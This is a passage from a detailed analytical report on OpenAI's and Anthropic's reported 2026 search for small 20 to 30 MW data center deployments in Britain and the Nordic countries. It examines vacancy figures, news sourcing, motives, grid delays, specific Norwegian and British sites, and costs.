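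Leaving a small site is expensive too. Bahr said a tenant moving to another colocation building has to rebuild its network connections and run the old and new systems side by side for a while. That makes a small site less attractive as a stopgap until a large campus opens.

Still, the extra work probably adds more to the cost than to the delay, because a company can negotiate several deals at once, as Anthropic did with its preliminary US leases. Also, when capacity is spread over many sites, one late landlord delays only 25 MW.

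### How much powered space was vacant

A bigger obstacle to renting was that the US had hardly any vacant space. Across the eight largest US markets, landlords had 148 MW vacant in mid-2026, or 1.4 percent of the total, based on CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). Tenants had taken up a net 1,456 MW in the previous six months, so the vacant space equaled about 18 days of demand at that rate.

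The European figures in the table come from CBRE's *Global Data Center Supply Can't Keep Up with Demand* (2026) and cover the first quarter of the year. The US vacancy rates and the European vacant megawatts are calculated from CBRE's other figures.

| Market | Total capacity | Vacancy | Vacant capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 4,497 MW | 0.2% | 10.8 MW |
| Atlanta | 1,803 MW | 1.6% | 29.5 MW |
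| Dallas-Fort Worth | 1,433 MW | 2.8% | 39.6 MW |
| Phoenix | 1,069 MW | 1.1% | 12.1 MW |
| Chicago | 911 MW | 2.2% | 20.0 MW |
| Silicon Valley | 509 MW | 4.2% | 21.2 MW |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | 491 MW | 0.2% | 1.1 MW |
| New York area | 190 MW | 7.2% | 13.7 MW |
| London | 1,338 MW | 8.6% | About 115 MW |
| Frankfurt | 1,223 MW | 5.0% | About 61 MW |
| Paris | 667 MW | 6.7% | About 45 MW |
| Amsterdam | 634 MW | 9.4% | About 60 MW |

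In four of the eight US markets, including Northern Virginia, vacant space totaled less than 20 MW. Only Dallas had more than 30 MW. The space in each market was probably spread over several buildings. JLL found at the end of 2025 that available capacity in North America was in "small, fragmented blocks", according to GlobeSt's *North American data center vacancy to remain zero for several years* (2026). A single vacant block of 20 to 30 MW was therefore probably very rare in the main US markets, if one existed at all. CBRE's count leaves out smaller markets and data centers that companies own for their own use, so a tenant might have found space there.

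The US vacancy rate fell from 1.6 percent in mid-2025 to 1.4 percent a year later, but total capacity grew by a third, so vacant capacity rose from roughly 130 MW to 148 MW. Demand also grew, so finding space did not get easier.

A tenant could also lease part of a nearly finished building. Builders in the eight US markets had 7,481 MW under construction, but customers had already reserved 80.4 percent of it. The remaining capacity, slightly under 1,500 MW, was enough for almost 60 deployments of 25 MW, though much of it may have been far from completion. Most North American tenants who signed leases around mid-2026 were contracting for delivery in 2028, according to BD+C's *Data center demand likely to be strong through at least 2028*. That was no sooner than many of the large campuses were due.

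The European markets of London, Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam together had about 280 MW vacant, nearly twice as much as the eight US markets, although their total capacity was only about a third as large. About 115 MW of the vacant capacity was in London. The property firm Savills put London's vacancy rate lower, at 7 percent, according to CoStar News' *Competition 'intensifying' for data centre sites in and around London* (2026). That would be about 94 MW if Savills counted the same buildings.

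Tenants in London took up a net 208 MW in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CBRE's *European data centre supply surges as growth expands beyond core markets* (2026). London's vacant space therefore equaled more than six months of demand, compared with less than three weeks in the US. A block of 20 to 30 MW was much more likely to be available in London, but it was not necessarily ready for new AI chips. w.media reports that some neoclouds in London were retrofitting older buildings because capacity was short.

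## The report of September 18, 2026

The best-sourced claim in the report by CNBC, a US business news network, is that Anthropic had made approaches about deployments of 20 to 30 MW in Britain and the Nordic countries. Four people familiar with the talks told CNBC this, and it is consistent with the vacant space in London and other European cities. Two of the four said OpenAI had been exploring similar deals in the Nordics. Only one person said that both companies had also discussed US sites of that size.

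### The sources

CNBC had either four or five sources, because accounts differ on whether that last person was one of the four. Santos and 李 both describe the source as another person, but 东方财富网's *数据中心需求生变* (2026), a fuller version from the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, describes the source as one of the same people. In 东方财富网's wording, the person understood that US talks were taking place, which may mean that he or she was not part of them.

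All the sources asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private. The outlets that relayed the report do not say whether these people worked for the AI companies, for landlords or for brokers. A landlord would know that Anthropic had asked about space but might not know why, and could also benefit if demand looked strong. But four people agreed that Anthropic made approaches in Europe, so it very likely did. The US talks are much less certain.

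Santos cites these people as saying that the companies wanted to add capacity quickly. 李 and 东方财富网 also mention speed, but they don't attribute it to these people, so this motive may have come from CNBC's reporters.

### The companies' responses and Tan's argument

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company was building a diverse set of compute sources to meet growing demand around the world. The spokesperson said that different workloads need different infrastructure, and that OpenAI assesses possible partners by its requirements, performance, reliability, timing and cost. OpenAI would not discuss particular talks, and Anthropic declined to comment.

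OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the search. Its statement could apply to almost any purchase, including the 8 GW site in Ohio. The company came closest to giving speed as a reason when it used the word "timing."

The argument for speed came mainly from Jabez Tan, head of research at Structure Research, who said small deals are often attractive because the customer gets usable capacity sooner. Taking a few megawatts at a site that already has power can be more practical than waiting for a much larger block at one site. Several small deployments can add up to substantial capacity if the work can run at separate sites.

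Tan was explaining why such deals appeal to customers in general, and did not claim to know about these talks. Tan's argument also depends on finding sites with spare power, so it applies better to London than to Northern Virginia, which had hardly any vacant space. And 20 or 30 megawatts is harder to find in one building than "a few megawatts".

### What remained unknown

The outlets that relayed the report do not name a site, landlord or type of chip. They give no prices, contract types or start dates, and do not say whether either company had signed anything. An approach could have been anything from an email asking about vacant space to a nearly finished contract.

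The biggest omission in the report is the total capacity each company wanted. The reported facts fit two 25 MW sites, which would be a trial or a way to serve one region, but they also fit forty, which would total a gigawatt and be a real change in how the company buys compute.

It is also unclear when the talks began and whether all of them were still going on. Santos writes that OpenAI "has been evaluating" Nordic opportunities. But 金融界's *Anthropic与OpenAI被曝寻求约20至30兆瓦小型AI数据中心交易* (2026), a summary the Chinese finance site labels as AI-generated, says OpenAI had explored them previously.

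### How later coverage changed the story

On September 20 the Russian trade site ServerNews published *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026), whose headline says the companies had "switched" to leasing small AI data centers. The headline is misleading because the companies were still in talks, and the small sites would add to their large projects rather than replace them. The article's text more accurately reports that they were considering small deals and were now interested in them as well as in large ones.

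The companies' other deals also contradict the idea of a switch. Two days before CNBC's report, 李 covered Anthropic's first data center lease in Australia, which ServerNews called one of the largest in the world. In October, Anthropic was in talks with Nscale about another very large contract, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*.

Other outlets made the sourcing look stronger than it was. Sostav.ru's *Anthropic и OpenAI начали искать ЦОДы меньшей мощности для ИИ* (2026) correctly says the companies were "also" considering small sites, but it reports the US talks as fact, without mentioning that the claim came from one person. 金融界 attributes OpenAI's Nordic search to other sources, as if they were different people from the four who spoke about Anthropic.

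There were plain errors as well:

- 李 credits JLL's forecast for inference to Structure Research in one passage, and dates Anthropic's August 2026 agreement with Nscale to the year before.
- 东方财富网 describes OpenAI's 10 GW milestone for Stargate as installed capacity, when it consisted of signed contracts. A reader would reasonably wonder why a company with 10 GW running needed another 25 MW.
- InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic шукають невеликі дата-центри для ШІ* (2026) places OpenAI's search in Scandinavia, a term that usually leaves out Finland and Iceland.

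### Whether delays caused the search

On September 22, Tom's Hardware published *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026), whose headline continues "as massive gigawatt projects lag". The article's subtitle is "Demand is the immediate concern". "Lag" could mean only that the gigawatt projects were unfinished, though many readers would take the headline to mean that late construction had driven the two companies to small sites.

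Neither company cited delays as a reason in its response to CNBC. Tan didn't either, and his point about the wait for a large block applies even when construction is on schedule. Outlets that relayed the report on September 18 gave other motives. ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic и OpenAI ищут более мелкие центры обработки данных* (2026) described the search as part of a race to deploy capacity, and 东方财富网 wrote of growing competition for infrastructure.

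Citing The Wall Street Journal, CNBC reported that Crusoe's smaller data centers are meant to be faster and cheaper to build than the large projects running late across the US. That describes the market for Crusoe's product but does not establish why OpenAI or Anthropic was looking for space. InternetUA went further than CNBC's sources and stated as fact that the reason was speed, since large sites take so long to build and connect.

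The record of delays gives the explanation some support in OpenAI's case. Two of the eight buildings at Abilene, with about 206 MW of IT load between them, were overdue in September. Eight small sites could have supplied the same capacity.

It fits Anthropic less well. None of the capacity Anthropic was known to be waiting for was overdue on September 18, although TeraWulf already expected one building at Lake Mariner to be late. Yet Anthropic's search is better documented than OpenAI's.

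If delays contributed to the search for data center space, expected delays seem a more plausible cause than an emergency over buildings already behind schedule. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes warns that late projects would hurt Anthropic's growth and profit margins and could force it to limit usage. A company that expects some of its landlords to run late has good reason to line up other space in advance.

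### Demand beyond what punctual projects could supply

Both companies would probably have been short of compute even if every builder had been on time, because most of the capacity in their agreements was not due until 2027 or later. The Information reported that Anthropic's products had already become less reliable in early 2026 because the company could not add servers fast enough. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even though the hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. Capelouto reported that buyers were also competing for the same buildings, including the one at Nscale's campus that went to Anthropic.

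The strongest evidence is Anthropic's decision in May 2026 to rent Colossus 1, which had more than 300 MW already running. Anthropic's first building at Lake Mariner was due that month and had only 42 MW, so late construction can hardly explain the rental. Anthropic was already willing to pay a high price for capacity it could use immediately, and small sites with power would meet the same need.

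Demand therefore probably explains more of Anthropic's search than delays do. It is less clear which factor mattered more for OpenAI, because its business was growing and its buildings were overdue.

### Inference, Europe and the spreading of suppliers

CNBC's report also linked small sites to the growth of inference. That growth explains why a small site is useful, but not why a company would prefer one to a large campus. McKinsey already puts inference at 20.9 GW in 2025, close to the 23.1 GW for training, yet OpenAI and Anthropic kept signing for very large sites. Growth in inference probably made small sites acceptable to companies that were short of capacity for other reasons.

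The companies may be interested in Europe because they want to serve customers locally. BeBeez reported that Anthropic had been recruiting someone in London to arrange data center deals, and wanted a person who knew both the established European hubs and newer markets such as the Nordics. It was hiring for a similar role in Sydney. By August, Anthropic had an arrangement with Volta, a seven-month-old startup that Forkast describes as the anchor of Anthropic's European capacity. InternetUA mentions being close to users as an advantage of small sites, but does not attribute the point to anyone in the talks.

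OpenAI paused its Stargate project in Britain in April because of energy prices and regulation, McCallion reported in *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. It had also wanted roughly half of a 230 MW campus in Narvik, Norway, but did not close the deal, and Microsoft took the capacity, Quartz (2026) reported. A few Nordic sites of 20 to 30 MW could have replaced part of the roughly 115 MW OpenAI gave up there. OpenAI would not say whether its reasons in Norway were the same as in Britain, so it is hard to tell what it hoped to do differently with smaller sites.

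Wanting to serve Europe from local sites does not explain the US talks, if the one person who described them was right. It also does not explain why the companies want only 20 to 30 megawatts, since a large European campus would be just as local.

Spreading compute across suppliers is more likely a side benefit of the small deals than their main purpose. OpenAI's statement suggests ordinary diversification, and Rolfes says Anthropic deliberately divided its compute among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, but a small site does little to reduce dependence on any of them. ServerNews puts Anthropic's agreements over 11 months at 14.8 GW. One 25 MW site would add less than 0.2 percent to that, and a dozen would add about 2 percent.

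The two companies may also have been following a wider trend. At an industry event covered by Bisnow, speakers said that interest was moving from giant remote campuses to sites of 100 MW or less near cities. Josh Rudin, a data center attorney, had seen clients seek smaller deployments "for various reasons". OpenAI and Anthropic could easily have had several different reasons each.

### What would tell the explanations apart

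Signed contracts would be good evidence of the motive. The table lists the terms and choices likely if each explanation were the main one.

| Main reason | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Late large projects | Talks that began after a known slip, and short terms that end when the late campus opens |
| Demand beyond even punctual projects | Immediate start dates, total capacity far above what was overdue, and renewals after the campuses open |
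| Growth in inference | Chips and networks suited only to inference, even where a larger site was available just as soon |
| Local service in Europe | Commitments to keep customers' data in the region, and few or no small sites in the US |
| Spreading suppliers | Many different landlords, and a willingness to wait for delivery |

Start dates and total capacity would be the most useful facts for explaining OpenAI's search. If the company wanted about 200 MW for a year, starting immediately, the overdue buildings at Abilene would be the obvious explanation. Those buildings would account for only a fifth of the capacity if it wanted a gigawatt for ten years.

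## Britain and the Nordic countries

OpenAI and Anthropic probably looked for blocks of 20 to 30 MW in the region mainly because connecting a large new data center to the grid can take years in Britain or Norway. London had vacant space that was already connected. In the Nordic countries, the quickest capacity was at sites with spare power, such as a former bitcoin mine in Norway that Anthropic had already arranged to use.

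### Anthropic's site in Tydal

In early August 2026 Volta, the startup behind much of Anthropic's European capacity, leased a data center in Tydal, a small municipality in central Norway. The owner is Bitdeer, a Singapore-registered cryptocurrency and AI company. The site's chairman, Haakon Bryhni, said in Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) that Volta's customer was a "leading American AI lab" that would sell services to Europe, but the agreement barred him from naming the lab. A day later Fossen (2026) wrote in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal* that it was probably Anthropic. By the end of the month Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that Anthropic had signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta.

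Some reports give the size as 121 MW and others as 133 MW. According to Digi.no, 121 MW is the IT load and 133 MW is the total. The IT load equals about five 25 MW deployments.

Bitdeer had removed the mining machines by the summer of 2026. It planned to start the first phase of the new data center by the end of the year and finish the second in the first quarter of 2027, so the first chips could be running about five months after Volta signed the lease. Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026) described the expansion as under way in October.

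The site can be ready that soon mainly because it already has 180 MW of power. Bitdeer is keeping 47 MW of that for its own AI cloud, which rents computing to outside customers. Those 47 MW would be enough for one deployment of the size CNBC reported, and almost enough for two, but nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has asked for them.

Anthropic is paying about $14 million per megawatt of IT load per year, somewhat less than the about $16 million in its West Virginia contract with Nscale. Volta's rent is much lower because it covers only the building and services. Bitdeer expects $4.7 billion over 16 years, or about $2.4 million per megawatt per year, according to w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026). An eight-year extension could bring the total to about $8 billion. Digi.no values the first 16 years at 55 billion kroner, but Evertiq's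 figure of 45 billion fits the dollar amount better.

Volta cannot leave the lease before the tenth year, but its contract with Anthropic lasts only six years. If Anthropic left at the end of its contract, Volta would have to find another customer or pay about $1.2 billion in rent over the next four years. Stanciuc expects lenders to ask about this gap first. In late August JPMorgan was still sounding out lenders for a $5 billion debt package for Volta, so the Tydal building could be ready before Volta has the money to equip it. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking, the equipment would cost about $3.1 billion, and the latest chips may cost more.

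### OpenAI's British project

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, with Nscale and Nvidia as partners. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*, the company would "explore" using up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. The project was planned for several sites, including Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle.

If the chips were GB300s, which Nscale planned to install elsewhere in England, the first 8,000 would have needed about 17 MW of IT load, and all 31,000 about 65 MW. The initial deployment, which OpenAI was considering a year before CNBC's report, would therefore have been slightly smaller than those in the report.

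OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data center project on April 9, 2026. It told Bloomberg Government that it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (*OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). The regulatory problem was copyright, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI pauses Stargate UK*, 2026).

Energy costs alone seem a weak reason to avoid Britain. A 17 MW site running constantly uses about 149 GWh a year, so even if electricity cost $100 more per megawatt-hour in Britain than elsewhere, it would add about $15 million a year. At the price of Anthropic's West Virginia contract, the same capacity with chips would cost around $270 million a year, so the expensive power would add 5 to 6 percent.

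OpenAI may have had other reasons for the pause. Bloomberg Government linked it to OpenAI cutting back its spending plans before a public listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also suggested that wider uncertainties were behind it.

The plan may never have been firm. In July 2026 The Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). A longer account, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), adds that official records showed no meeting between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. People familiar with the planning told The Guardian that the government had rushed the two companies into a deal so that it could announce something during Donald Trump's visit. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to the area. OpenAI repeated its April statement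 when asked whether any of its own people had.

OpenAI was still interested in Britain in December 2026, when it was one of the bidders for a site at a former steelworks in Teesside, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* (2026). Amazon was the favorite. The site is due to have 1.4 GW of power in 2029 and 3.2 GW in 2032, too late to help with a shortage in 2026.

### The wait for power in Britain

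Nscale's data center at Loughton, in Essex near London, shows how long a new connection can take. Nscale planned to start with 50 MW, about as much as two of the deployments CNBC described, and expand to 90 MW. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the date for the site to open with 23,000 GB300 chips.

By July, The Next Web was reporting that Nscale could not get the electricity to switch the site on. It blamed Britain's slow grid connections more than Nscale, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). Cawley's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) described the same problem in early October. Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026) reported that enough power might not arrive until the early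 to mid-2030s.

Microsoft, which was to be the main tenant, withdrew in October, as DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reported. Slashdot attributes the withdrawal to the wait for power. That is plausible, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Microsoft declined to comment and Reuters gave no reason.

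Nscale owns a maker of modular data centers and planned to use some at Loughton. It can deliver these factory-built units in months, while a fixed building takes 24 to 36 months. But the units need the same grid connection, so they would not have solved the problem there.

Britain has tried to shorten the wait for grid connections. It used to offer them roughly in the order developers applied, so speculative projects could hold up those that were ready to build. Under a reform the regulator approved in 2025, projects that are ready and fit national plans move ahead. This helps serious developers, but where the local network is full, they still have to wait for new lines and substations.

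The government has also designated AI Growth Zones, where it promises data center developers easier planning and better access to power. The zone in the North East, which includes Cobalt Park, added little at first. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), which relays research by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, reports that ten large data centers in the region already had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone, and that no others were planned. The government had said the zone could attract up to £20 billion, but that figure was an estimate of the investment needed to use all of the site's electricity supply.

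The zones mainly support buildings that do not exist yet, so none of this helps a company that wants 25 MW within months. London's vacant space was a better prospect, though it had room for at most four deployments of that size.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Narvik

OpenAI's Norwegian project was much larger than its British one. Stargate Norway, near Narvik in the far north, was to have 230 MW at first and perhaps another 290 MW later. Nscale announced it in 2025 with OpenAI and the Norwegian industrial group Aker, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

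OpenAI never signed for its share of the Stargate Norway data center, and Microsoft took the capacity in April 2026. Microsoft is renting 30,000 Vera Rubin chips there, in addition to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment at the site, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI still expects to use Narvik, but as Microsoft's customer. Quartz reported that OpenAI told CNBC it was "moving ahead" with its Norwegian plans and that renting through Microsoft made better use of money it had already committed to Azure. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was looking for small Nordic sites to replace what it had lost at Narvik, though it may have wanted capacity sooner.

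Narvik will not be ready before 2027. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that the contractor Hent, which already had an order for one 25 MW building, had signed for two more with a combined 75 MW by early September 2026. Construction had started and was due to end in 2027. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, Microsoft's 30,000 additional chips would need about 93 MW, nearly all of the three buildings' 100 MW, and the earlier commitment probably needs more space. Nscale raised $790 million for the site in May, with an option to seek the same amount again for another 115 MW (Nscale, 2026).

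### Nscale's 30 MW site at Glomfjord

At Glomfjord, also in northern Norway, Nscale is developing a 30 MW site for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). In October 2026 the site was about six months late, with only 6.4 MW running.

ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026), citing DCD, reports that people familiar with the project gave several causes for the six-month delay to Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway. A transformer fire in December 2025 destroyed electrical equipment, but temporary generators kept the cooling running and the fire did not delay the project much. Nscale fixed leaks in the cooling system within weeks. Slow construction and restrictions by the local authorities are therefore more likely to be the main causes. Nscale had warned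 its customer in advance and paid no penalty.

Finding workers in a remote place can also be difficult. Nscale rented a floating hotel to house its builders near the site. *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the vessel as a detention barge. The data center in Tydal is building 15 houses.

Nscale's inexperience may have made the delay worse. Its five operating data centers had a combined capacity of only 55 MW in September. But the case shows that a 30 MW project can run late for the same reasons as a large campus.

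| Site | Size | User | Status in autumn 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tydal, Norway | 121 MW of IT load | Anthropic, through Volta | First phase due at the end of 2026 | Digi.no, Stanciuc |
| Narvik, Norway | 100 MW under construction | Microsoft, which is to supply OpenAI | Due in 2027 | Fenstad, Quartz |
| Glomfjord, Norway | 30 MW | ByteDance | 6.4 MW running, about six months late | ServerNews, EconoTimes |
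| Stargate UK | 8,000 chips at first, or about 17 MW | OpenAI | Paused since April | OpenAI, Bloomberg Government |
| Loughton, England | 50 MW, later 90 MW | Microsoft until October | Waiting for power, possibly until the 2030s | Computer Weekly, Slashdot |

### How the Nordic countries differ

CNBC's sources spoke of the Nordics in general, but conditions differ a good deal from one country to another.

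**Norway** gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower. The north produces more than it uses and has limited lines to send the rest south, so power there is usually cheap. Converge Digest also lists Narvik's cool climate and proximity to European network routes among its attractions. But a grid connection is hard to get. Nscale has applied for 1 GW in Helgeland and 140 MW for another site near Narvik. *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reports that the queue was so full in June 2026 that the Helgeland project could get its power only if others dropped out. A site that already has a connection, like Tydal, is therefore especially valuable.

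**Sweden** has cheap power in the north and tighter supply in the south, where most people live. It became less attractive in July 2023, when it ended a tax break that had spared data centers most of the electricity tax. **Finland** decided in 2025 to end a similar break.

In November 2026 the British renewable energy company Downing announced plans for more than 500 MW of data centers, with its most advanced projects in central Sweden and southern Finland. It offers land with grid access, according to Compute Forecast's *UK Based Downing Renewable Developments Head Towards an Expansion into Data Centers* (2026). A buyer would still have to wait for someone to build the data centers.

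**Denmark** is the closest of the five to Germany's large data center market. It relies heavily on wind power and trades a lot of electricity with its neighbors, so its prices follow Germany's more closely than northern Norway's do.

**Iceland** gets almost all its electricity from hydropower and geothermal energy and has no power cable to any other country. The lack of a cable protects it from price spikes in Europe but also prevents it from importing electricity in a dry year. In the winter of 2021 to 2022, low reservoirs led the national power company to cut supplies to data centers and aluminum smelters. A company could still use Iceland for work that it can move elsewhere when power runs short.

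### What cheap power, cold air and distance are worth

Cheap power matters much less to a company renting chips than to one renting a building. A site drawing a constant 25 MW uses 219,000 MWh a year, so saving $50 per megawatt-hour would be worth about $11 million a year. That is under 3 percent of the roughly $400 million that 25 MW costs with chips at the West Virginia rate, but about 23 percent of the roughly $48 million it costs as powered space.

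If a company values the capacity at what it pays, having 25 MW with chips one month earlier is worth about $33 million, or three years of savings from Norway's cheaper power. A company in a hurry should therefore choose London over Norway if London is ready even a few months sooner. That fits with Anthropic's looking in both places.

A cold climate reduces the power needed for cooling. Tydal's planned total load is only 10 percent higher than its IT load, while Epoch AI assumes 40 percent for data centers outside the largest cloud companies. With 25 MW in total, a site like Tydal could run almost 23 MW of computers, compared with about 18 MW at a site with 40 percent overhead. The climate may not explain the whole difference, because new liquid-cooled systems are efficient in warmer places too.

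Distance is a minor drawback. The table gives the shortest possible round-trip time through optical fiber, based on straight-line distances. Real cables are longer, and equipment adds some delay.

| Location | To London | To Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| London | — | 6 ms |
| Copenhagen | 10 ms | 7 ms |
| Stockholm | 14 ms | 12 ms |
| Helsinki | 18 ms | 15 ms |
| Tydal | 15 ms | 14 ms |
| Narvik | 21 ms | 21 ms |
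| Reykjavik | 19 ms | 24 ms |

Even Narvik and Reykjavik are close enough for spoken conversation with an AI model, so capacity and price should matter more than distance in choosing among sites in Britain and the Nordic countries.

### Where customers want their data

The European Union's main privacy law, the GDPR, restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, but it does not generally require companies to process that data inside Europe. It applies in all five Nordic countries, including Norway and Iceland, which are not EU members. Britain has its own version.

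Some customers have stricter requirements than the law. Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* describes "sovereign compute" as systems that allow sensitive data to be processed within national borders. A British government department with that requirement could not use Tydal, however cheap its power. Nscale used the term more loosely when it offered Stargate Norway for sovereign work from across Europe.

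This gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to have some capacity in Britain as well as on the continent, though a small site would probably be enough. But for some customers, sovereignty means depending less on American companies, and an OpenAI or Anthropic deployment in London would not give them that.

### Why blocks of 20 to 30 MW

Of these explanations, the shortage of quickly available power best fits the reported deal size. A new 50 MW connection at Loughton might not be available until the 2030s, and Norway's connection queue was full. A company that needed capacity within a year had to look for sites that already had power, which in London were mostly vacant data halls.

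The size also matches how Nordic developers build. Nscale's first building at Narvik has 25 MW, and the whole Glomfjord project has 30 MW. A customer asking for 20 to 30 MW may be asking for one building.

The companies may have wanted a site in Britain because customers care where their data is stored, but this is a weaker explanation for wanting several sites in the Nordics. The region's cheap power and cold air benefit large sites at least as much as small ones.

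When Tydal, a Norwegian site with power for 121 MW of computers, became available, Anthropic took all of its capacity. This suggests that Anthropic did not prefer small sites as such. Probably few sites with that much power had no tenant, so smaller blocks may have been its second choice.

### The case against

The obvious local objection to data centers is that they use a lot of power and employ few people. Tydal's data center has about 50 staff and is expected to have 100 jobs once it has expanded, including some for customers' own experts. 100 jobs at 180 MW is about 14 for every 25 MW. The British government says the AI Growth Zone in Lanarkshire, Scotland, will support more than 3,400 jobs (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). Such totals usually include construction and suppliers, so they are not directly comparable with Tydal's permanent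 staff.

Bryhni argues that Tydal will benefit the whole community through jobs, new houses and extra fiber-optic cables. Fifty more jobs is a real gain for a small municipality. The case is weaker where a factory could use the same electricity and employ more people.

Data centers and other industries compete most sharply for power where the grid is full. In Norway, power that the grid operator promises to a data center is not available to other industry in the same area. Iceland's aluminum smelters already use most of the country's electricity. Small sites are easier to fit in, but forty sites of 25 MW need as much electricity as a 1 GW campus, and many more communities have to decide whether to accept a data center.

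Converting a bitcoin mine largely avoids this problem, because the mine was already using the power. The Norwegian government said in 2025 that it wanted to temporarily stop new data centers for the most power-hungry kinds of cryptocurrency mining because they create few jobs. An AI data center with so few staff is open to the same criticism, though its supporters can argue that more people use what it produces.

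Some critics in Britain object to how the government makes its decisions. Businesses made up 79.3 percent of the organizations at ministers' meetings on data centers between July 2024 and June 2026, according to research that EuropeanPowell relays. In October 2026 the government was considering making developers invest in local communities (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). Such a rule might win over some neighbors but would add to the cost of building in Britain. The government has no plans to slow construction, and in November its growth minister called data centers "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

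## What followed, and what quick capacity costs

Most of the deals that became public in the eleven weeks after CNBC's report were large. None is known to be a deployment of 20 to 30 MW, so it is still unclear whether the talks led to contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute it could use quickly on short-term contracts, and gave this as a main reason for its operating loss.

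### How a small contract can stay out of the news

Neither company has announced a small deal, but that is only weak evidence that neither signed one. At the price of Anthropic's contract with Nscale in West Virginia, 25 MW with chips would cost about $2.4 billion over six years. That is less than 0.3 percent of the roughly $895 billion in future spending that Anthropic disclosed in November. Anthropic's prospectus names its largest suppliers, but it could easily include a contract that small in a total without naming it.

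Suppliers often keep the customer's name secret, even for much larger deals. Fossen, for example, could only write that the customer at Tydal was probably Anthropic. Nscale's first $45 billion contract was with an unnamed large technology company until Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Aker-selskap inngikk stor datasenterkontrakt med Anthropic*. In mid-October, Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter article *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* that the data center company IREN had an unannounced multiyear deal with Anthropic.

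A small deployment in an existing building also leaves few traces. If a neocloud signs the lease, the landlord may have no reason to mention OpenAI or Anthropic. Satellite images and permits would probably show nothing new either.

### The deals that did appear

In October, a month after Anthropic's very large Australian lease became public, the company was discussing a second $45 billion deal with Nscale, according to *Nscale er i dialog om ny milliardavtale med KI-gigant* (Røise, 2026). On the first contract's terms, that would buy about another 460 MW, equivalent to roughly 18 sites of 25 MW.

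Anthropic also rented much more from SpaceX. By October, a series of agreements had raised the total from about $45 billion to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini.

Two other projects were meant to provide Anthropic with capacity later. In early October, the developer Hut 8 held a launch event for its Louisiana campus, which is due to supply Anthropic with 245 MW of usable compute from the second quarter of 2027. Anthropic was also in talks to lease up to a gigawatt from Stream Data Centers, according to Parekh.

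In November Anthropic agreed to buy $3.4 billion of gas-fired power equipment, the largest such purchase by an AI company, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). Generating its own power makes the most sense for a company building large new sites, because small sites can often use power that is already there.

A contract with the cloud company Akamai is harder to classify. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* describes it as a lease of capacity for CPUs, the ordinary processors found in any server. AI agents need CPUs to run the programs they write and to open web pages, while the model runs on AI chips. Akamai has servers in many cities, so the capacity may well be spread over small sites, but that would be little evidence of where Anthropic wants to run its models.

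The sites OpenAI announced in Georgia and Ohio over the summer were also large, as was the Teesside site it was bidding for in December.

These deals show that both companies went on seeking large sites. Small deals are much less likely to become public, so the companies may have been renting small sites as well. Measured AI, a newsletter on AI construction, projects that Anthropic's capacity will grow from 5 GW in 2026 to 9.5 GW in 2027. Ten sites of 25 MW would provide less than 6 percent of that growth.

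### What short-term compute did to Anthropic's results

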